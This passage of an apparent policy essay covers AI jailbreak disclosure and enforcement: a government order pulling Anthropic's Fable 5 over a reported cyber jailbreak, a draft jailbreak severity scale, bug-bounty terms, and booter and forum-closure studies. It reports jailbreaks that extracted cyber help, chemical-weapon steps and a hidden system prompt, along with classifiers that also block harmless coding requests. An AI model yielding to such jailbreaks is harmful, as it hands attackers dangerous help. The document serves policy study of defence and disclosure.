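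A comparison from July suggests that some leading models were easier to break than Fable 5, the subject of the government's order. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for several developers, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, whereas Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Those results did not guarantee that either model was secure, and within a week AI Frontiers published an article, co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, that mentioned a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the government had acted against the model that someone reported, while the makers of more easily broken models faced no such interruption.

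### How the dispute ended

Three of Anthropic's safety and security staff were due to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Willison quotes an Axios report from that day in which an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

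Both sides had other reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would dislike the government being able to switch off its products. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a political aim more than a technical finding.

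The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted a tradeoff like this, arguing that nobody could remove the ability the researchers had used without making the model worse at repairing code. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, its classifiers stopped fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, though still more than those on Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

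Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and reserve computing power for government research. Much of this extended arrangements that were nearly two years old, so the order may have mainly sped up cooperation that was already under way.

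For outsiders, the most useful result was a programme for reporting jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for many companies. Anyone can submit a jailbreak that gets cybersecurity help from Fable 5. AI Frontiers describes the terms as unusually open. Finders sign no secrecy agreement, may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Anthropic's older programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons pays finders but forbids them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission.

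AI Frontiers attributes this difference to outside pressure, arguing that Anthropic became more open about the one subject where the government had just embarrassed it. The timing supports that reading, but there is another reason to be more secretive about biology. Software owners can repair a flaw once they know about it, but a published recipe for a poison stays dangerous.

### A scale for jailbreaks

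The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic called this one minor, while the government treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic started drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July 2026. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

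Graders give a jailbreak points on each of the draft's four criteria, which are called capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

Suppose a hobbyist finds a prompt that makes a model discover a serious flaw in one popular web server and write a working attack on it at the first attempt. No scanner or rival model can find that flaw, so the jailbreak scores 4, the maximum, for capability gain. It scores high for ease of weaponisation but 0 for breadth, because it works on only one flaw. The hobbyist tells only the developer, in confidence, so discoverability is also 0. Graders add the points to reach a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Here they probably would raise it, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason for raising the level.

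If the hobbyist posts the prompt on Discord instead, discoverability rises to the maximum, although the model behaves as before. If every scanner can already find the flaw, capability gain is 0, so scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however many people have it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of the company's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and one that produces a harmless example familiar from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

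If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the jailbreak Amazon reported would probably also score CJS-0. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale that would probably give a score of zero to the jailbreak that had just led to its product going offline. The rule is still sensible, and Amazon is one of the partners. But someone other than the developer should decide what existing tools can do, since the whole score may depend on it.

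CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to make that judgement. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and choose a response to match, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. Denning similarly said that prosecutors in the Neidorf case should have consulted neutral experts. CNAS published its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic's. The two sets overlap, but CNAS's includes depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition because an attacker gets far more from an agent that keeps working than from a single reply.

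Resilient Cyber warns that a jailbreak score could mislead in the same way as CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. For years American agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, under rules that the federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced. But the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an intruder could reach through it. A jailbreak score could similarly overlook where a prompt is used, and a prompt that is a nuisance in a shop's chatbot can be an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The writer would like an independent body to own the scale and suggests OWASP, a security nonprofit with its own scoring system for AI. He acknowledges that he is a founding member of the scoring project.

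By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). These categories are close to Anthropic's, so the July draft probably influenced them. The system is still a proposal, but Anthropic had already used the vocabulary in September, when it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

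### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

When Fable 5 came out in June, Pliny, as usual, claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, in this case on cybersecurity and chemistry, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Pliny also posted what was supposedly its hidden system prompt. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. It was little concerned about the system prompt, since it publishes such prompts itself and leaves them out of its severity scale.

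In July Pliny announced a broad jailbreak but did not release it, citing the political climate and the fear that more models would be banned. Before then, Pliny had usually published jailbreaks as soon as a model came out.

Pliny's stated reasons for withholding the method concerned governments, not giving the developer time to fix the problem. Unless the developer also received the method, withholding it was closer to deterrence than to the coordinated disclosure it resembled.

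It was an odd kind of deterrence, however. John Draper kept quiet to stay out of prison, but Pliny's stated worry was about the models, which makes sense for someone who wants AI to have fewer restrictions. After June, jailbreakers had to consider that a spectacular success might make a model unavailable to everyone, including other jailbreakers. The government had not aimed its order at hobbyists, but the order gave them a reason to hold back that account bans had not.

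Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what happens to the method. Fewer people can misuse a jailbreak that stays private, and it would score 0 for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. But a developer who has not seen it cannot fix the weakness it exploits, and someone with worse intentions may find the same method. Pliny's public boast at least gave warning that a jailbreak existed.

One person's decision is also weak evidence of a trend, especially since Pliny is unusually prominent and had more reason than most to expect officials to notice. Threats can also have the opposite effect. AI Frontiers cites an independent researcher who published six flaws in Microsoft's products, and treats the case as a lesson in what happens when companies make legal threats or break their promises.

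Someone who wants to report a jailbreak privately may find no one to accept the report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed Elon Musk's xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching partly redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting security flaws. Google believes such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist. It asks users to flag bad answers with buttons in the product, which leave no room to explain the method.

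### What the law covers

No official action in June 2026 made jailbreaking a crime. The export order restricted who could use a product. An executive order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June, had set up a clearinghouse for federal agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities, but Masnick notes that the order did not provide for banning models. The government therefore used a power meant for sensitive exports, without a hearing. Anthropic says it wants Congress to write rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

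The legal position of people who jailbreak models still depends on older laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act clearly covers the use of stolen access keys, as in Microsoft's case, but it is much less certain whether it covers someone who logs in normally and types an unusual request. Terms of service matter more to most hobbyists because a company can enforce them by itself.

The law can also discourage companies from reading or acknowledging reports of risks in their models. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of such risks might later help people sue it for negligence. A company therefore has less to explain in court if it never acknowledges a report. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from advanced AI, but retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had opposed the bill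 from the start. Limiting liability might make companies less afraid to read reports, but it would also give them less reason to act on them. Requiring companies to acknowledge every serious report would address the problem more directly.

Researchers from six American universities have started to build a way to report AI flaws that does not depend on a company's goodwill. In July 2026 they released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports to CERT, the centre at Carnegie Mellon that began setting deadlines for software companies in 2000. CERT can pass a report to every company affected, but AI developers do not have to respond.

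In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted cybersecurity professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Amazon's researchers could presumably pass the vetting, but a hobbyist who keeps to a pseudonym could not, and would have to go on testing the public model under terms that forbid it.

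## Whether engagement or enforcement has worked better

AI companies now invite some outsiders in and threaten others, but nobody has fairly tested which approach does more good. The four histories allow a rough comparison, and researchers have measured much more carefully how police action and forum closures affected a few other online groups. The evidence favours engagement for finding flaws and getting them repaired. Enforcement has reduced the number of people misusing a system, usually for weeks or months, and works best against businesses that sell access.

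### The cases compared

High confidence in the table means that the evidence for the judgement is good, not that the effect was large.

| Case | Engagement | Enforcement | Technical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone phreaks | AT&T hardly tried it, but got useful fault reports when it did (low confidence) | Arrests probably deterred some casual users, though fraud still reached a record in 1977 (low) | Separate signalling ended the blue box (high) |
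| Computer hackers | Bounties led to many cheap repairs (high) | The 1990 raids hurt bystanders and led to few convictions (high) | Repairs worked where owners installed them (high) |
| Amateur biologists | FBI outreach built contacts and some trust, with no proven effect on attacks (medium) | German rules kept most groups away from genetic modification, including harmless work (medium) | Screening can stop dangerous DNA orders, but only at suppliers that take part (medium) |
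| Jailbreakers of hosted models | Contests found serious weaknesses, but it is unclear how many led to repairs (medium) | Bans and forum closures moved some people elsewhere, with an unknown effect on misuse (low) | Better safeguards made jailbreaks much slower to find (medium) |
| Users of altered open-weight models | Almost nobody has tried it (low) | Removing models from websites deters casual users but leaves existing copies (medium) | Filtering training data may help before release, but no repair reaches existing copies (medium) |

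Harm is the most important measure, but it has the least evidence. The Department of Defense's first bounty found 138 flaws, but nobody knows how many of them an intruder would have used. Police can count arrests but not the frauds those arrests deterred. The harm that enforcement did is easier to document. Eight people at Steve Jackson Games lost their jobs, and Steve Kurtz spent four years as a suspect or defendant over harmless bacteria.

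Enforcement is better at reducing the number of people who use an unlock. An arrest or a closed forum deters people with only a mild interest, who are usually the majority. Engagement can draw more people in, because prizes for newcomers teach people to jailbreak and the FBI's conferences helped amateur biology grow.

The authorities have clearly learned more through engagement than through enforcement. Phreaks told AT&T's engineers about faulty circuits, and students warned the FBI about engineered yeast. After the government's order in June 2026, by contrast, Pliny announced a jailbreak but withheld the method.

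How quickly a flaw is fixed depends mostly on the system's owner. The Department of Defense acted within days on the reports it received, while AT&T left a known flaw in place for years. Engagement gives owners information about flaws, so it helps only if they are willing to act on it.

Any of the three responses can harm legitimate users, but engagement harms them least. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government's order and the repair that ended it both hindered legitimate users. A bounty does not hinder them until a repair follows.

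### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of the effect of police action come from research on booters, websites that flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and many customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent. Launching these attacks is illegal in most countries, but for years booter users told one another that it was practically legal.

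Researchers can count many of these attacks by running decoy machines that look like the badly configured servers booters exploit. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. The researchers used the rising trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect, then looked for periods when the real number fell well below that. They found five such periods, and each matched a well-publicised court case, seizure or closure. They judged a British advertising campaign separately, by comparing attacks on British and American targets. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar model to four datasets on two later rounds of seizures.

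| Action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| British police run warning adverts (December 2017 to June 2018) | Growth stops in the UK | 7 to 8 months |
| Police seize one large booter, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
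| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software (October 2018) | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses and arrest seven people (December 2022) | 20% to 40% fewer | Up to 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses (May 2023) | No clear change | None |

Court sentences had no consistent effect. The 40% drop after the Mirai case is the largest in the table, but Collier and colleagues discount it because it varied greatly between countries and other events may have disrupted the market at the time. Seizing a single booter had little lasting effect, since customers soon found another. It could also provoke revenge. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled for four weeks after Dutch police led the seizure of Webstresser.

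Broader actions had longer-lasting effects because they made it hard to find any working booter. The owner of HackForums closed its booter section after an FBI agent phoned, and customers lost the place where they compared services. Arrests over the previous two months, connected with two booters, may have contributed to the 13-week drop. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, and the trade later scattered across Discord and Telegram.

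The adverts were the gentlest measure and, on the British figures, had the longest-lasting effect. The National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts that showed a legal warning to young people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, then stayed level until August 2018, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Collier and colleagues think the campaign discouraged people who had not yet started.

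That result comes from one campaign in one country, and only 517 people clicked on the adverts in the first month, though others may have read the warning without clicking. In a stricter test, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) compared six European countries that ran similar campaigns in 2021 and 2022 with six that did not. They found mixed results and concluded that the adverts were not clearly effective in the short term. Adverts are cheap enough to keep testing, but the British figures don't justify relying on them.

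The seizures of December 2022 took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 that police targeted, 25 came back, typically within a day and at a similar address. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that booters also came back after the 2018 seizures, and that one was among the million most popular websites again within three days. The revived sites of 2022 drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, yet attacks recovered within about six weeks, probably because customers found other services. All 11 booters targeted in May 2023 came back. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may explain less of the first drop in attacks than the table suggests.

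Some effects lasted longer than the fall in attacks. British police had set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. They wanted customers to wonder whether the police ran the next site they tried, according to *Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research. HackForums members became more worried about arrest, and fewer claimed that booting was legal. Of the 48 booters, 23 never returned, and one operator advertised for freelance programming work. Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters, so they may have been inclined to favor the operation, which makes their modest verdict easier to believe.

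These findings apply best to businesses that sell jailbroken access, such as Kriminal. A seller needs a website, a way to take payments and a reputation, and police can disrupt all of them. Hobbyists who write their own prompts need no supplier. They are probably also more skilled than booter customers, very few of whom used a proxy when they visited the seized sites. Warning adverts would be harder to copy, because jailbreaking a chatbot is often not a crime, and an advert that called it one would be false in those cases. An altered open-weight model also keeps working after the site that supplied it disappears, whereas booter customers need the service for every attack.

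### What happens when a forum closes

Nobody counted the people who moved to other sites when Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but researchers have tracked the members of several forums that companies closed over harassment or extremism.

Closing a forum usually improves the site that hosted it. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) reviews research on Reddit's 2015 bans. Many members left after the bans, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. Reddit's milder "quarantine", which hides a forum from searches and adds a warning, cut recruitment substantially but had little effect on existing members. *The Great Ban* (2024) examines Reddit's closure of nearly 2,000 forums in 2020. About 16% of the affected users left, and the rest became slightly less abusive on average, although about 5% became much more abusive.

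*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities to the websites they set up after Reddit shut them out, comparing the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell by about 55% among supporters of Donald Trump from r/The_Donald and by about 73% among the self-described involuntary celibates of r/Incels. Both new sites also attracted fewer newcomers. Members who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, and most posted less afterwards. The Trump supporters became more abusive about their opponents, while the r/Incels community showed no clear change.

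Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, was harder to close because it ran its own website. In September 2022, after a public campaign by one of its victims, a series of internet companies stopped protecting or carrying it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that the forum went offline for about a week that month and another week in October. Members talked on Telegram in the meantime and came back when the forum did.

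By the end of the year, activity on Kiwi Farms was down by about half. Some 87% of casual members had left, but half of the core members, who had written most of the posts, stayed. The publicity brought in nearly 1,500 newcomers, who were more abusive than the old members for their first few weeks. The campaigners had lost interest within weeks, and the forum later regained its old level of activity for a time. The researchers concluded that such a campaign is unlikely to work unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the site.

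Replacement sites do not always last. Reagle's *Community fission* describes Ovarit, which moderators of a banned Reddit forum started in 2020. It gathered more than 1,600 users within weeks but announced in 2025 that it was closing. Some members of banned forums also move somewhere better. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit banned two forums hostile to women, more of their members turned up in a forum for people trying to leave the movement those forums belonged to. Closing a jailbreaking forum may likewise do more good if its members have a legitimate alternative, such as official contests or reporting programmes.

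Closing a jailbreak forum would probably also drive away casual members and leave a committed core. But thousands of people can use a single working prompt, so halving the activity would achieve less than it would on a harassment forum, where the posts themselves do much of the harm.

These studies may also underestimate how well jailbreaking communities would survive a closure. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose communities that moved together to public websites, partly because private channels would have been much harder to study. Jailbreakers, however, went to Discord servers, some of which outsiders cannot find.

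### What fifteen quiet years can show

The absence of any known attack from an amateur biology laboratory is only weak evidence that the FBI's outreach worked, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that without outreach one would expect 0.05 incidents a year, or one every 20 years, and that outreach halves the rate to 0.025. Both numbers are invented. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of none in a given period is e^(−rate × years). For fifteen years, the results are:

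- without outreach, e^(−0.05 × 15) = e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47
- with outreach, e^(−0.025 × 15) = e^(−0.375) ≈ 0.69

Fifteen quiet years are fairly likely whether or not outreach works. They are only about 1.5 times as likely if it does, so a person who started out undecided should now put the chance that it works at about 59%. At these rates, it would take about 92 quiet years for the evidence to favour outreach by ten to one. Even if outreach had removed the risk completely, fifteen quiet years would be only about 2.1 times as likely as if it had no effect.

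The quiet record would be much stronger evidence if amateurs had been dangerous to begin with. If the rates were ten times higher, at 0.5 and 0.25 incidents a year, the factor would be about 43. But if *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* is right about how little most amateurs could do, the true rate was probably low with or without the FBI.

Germany offers a rough comparison. Amateurs there told Eireiner that they had at most occasional contact with regulators, and her study describes no attack from their laboratories either. This shows that a community can have no known attacks without regular outreach, but not that outreach is useless, because German law also kept most of these amateurs away from genetic modification.

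The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that agents and amateurs got to know each other through the FBI's outreach and shared some useful information. To test whether the outreach made anyone safer, the FBI could count the tips it received, the false alarms that a phone call settled and the unsafe projects that people changed after asking for advice. Those events are common enough to measure within a few years.

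### Objections to the comparison

Critics of engagement say that it reaches people who were harmless anyway. This is largely true of the FBI's meetings, and it makes engagement look more effective than it is. A businessman using a blue box to cut his telephone bill would not have accepted an invitation to report faults, so a programme that invited reports would have worked with easier people than the police did. The objection is weaker for bounties that lead to repairs, because a repair stops everyone from exploiting the fault.

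Supporters of enforcement argue that its main benefit is invisible because nobody records the crimes that fear prevents. The booter studies partly avoid this problem by counting all attacks, whoever launches them. If fear stops people from attacking, the total falls, and it did fall for several weeks after some police actions. AI companies could measure something similar by publishing how many requests they blocked before and after a wave of bans, though these counts would not include anyone who had switched to another company's model or an open-weight one.

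Engagement may also depend on the threat of enforcement. The Department of Defense's promise of legal protection mattered because people who hacked its websites could otherwise be prosecuted. The FBI hinted to amateurs that cooperating might spare them new regulations. *Trust, but Verify*, which proposes reforms to the oversight of risky biology research, pairs outreach with rules because trust and awareness help people comply.

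People do not need a threat to take part. Entrants worked on Anthropic's 2025 challenge for two days before the company offered any prize money, and they could have avoided all risk by staying away. Threats are more useful for discouraging misuse, but they do damage when they also cover honest testing, as with the security researchers who found flaws and told nobody.

The history of the blue box suggests that technical repair did more than either engagement or enforcement. That is probably true wherever an owner can make a lasting repair. But owners often need outsiders to tell them what to repair, which is the best argument for engagement. Enforcement can give owners time to make the repair. The more successful actions against booters reduced attacks for 3 to 13 weeks, while Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique within 18 days of the government's order. A few weeks would have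 done little for AT&T, which took decades to replace its signalling.

### When each response has the stronger case

Motive matters, but outsiders can rarely see it, so they have to judge by conduct. The case for engagement is stronger when someone reports a jailbreak or demonstrates it without harming anyone, while the case for enforcement is stronger when someone uses stolen access keys, sells jailbroken access or withholds a finding to extort money. Publishing a working method without warning the developer is harder to classify, but a company has a weak case for punishing the finder if it offers no way to report the method privately.

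The booter evidence suggests that enforcement against sellers works better when it hits many services at once, because closing one mostly helps its competitors. If model suppliers, payment firms and web hosts all cut off a group of sellers in the same week, customers will struggle to find a replacement, at least for a while. Model suppliers should use that time to fix the flaws that the sellers' jailbreaks exploited, since some of the sellers will come back.

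Severe potential harm can justify a company acting before it knows a user's motive. If a user gets detailed instructions for a biological weapon, the company has good reason to block further answers and suspend the account immediately. Honest testers suspended by mistake need a quick appeal. A rude poem or a fictional fight scene justifies a refusal at most.

Reports of a flaw are most useful when the owner can fix it quickly. In that case, punishing the person who found it achieves little, because the method will soon stop working for everyone, and the punishment may discourage future reports. If a fix will take years, a published method can do damage for longer, which strengthens the case for delaying publication, up to a fixed deadline, and for prosecuting people who profit from the method.

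The effect of a ban also depends on what the person can use instead. Someone who loses access to the best closed model can switch to an open-weight one that is only months behind. If open models already do the task well, a ban takes away almost nothing and the company can no longer see what the person is doing, so it is usually better to block the request and leave the account open. If the task is dangerous and only the newest closed models can do it, a ban does remove an ability, though probably only for some months.

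Companies should review their bans as open models improve, because neither a bounty nor an account ban gives a company much influence over someone who has a capable model at home. Engagement then has to reach the developers and hosts of open models before release, while they can still test the safeguards or withhold the files. Police can still investigate what people do with a model's help, since laws against fraud and computer break-ins apply whichever model they used.
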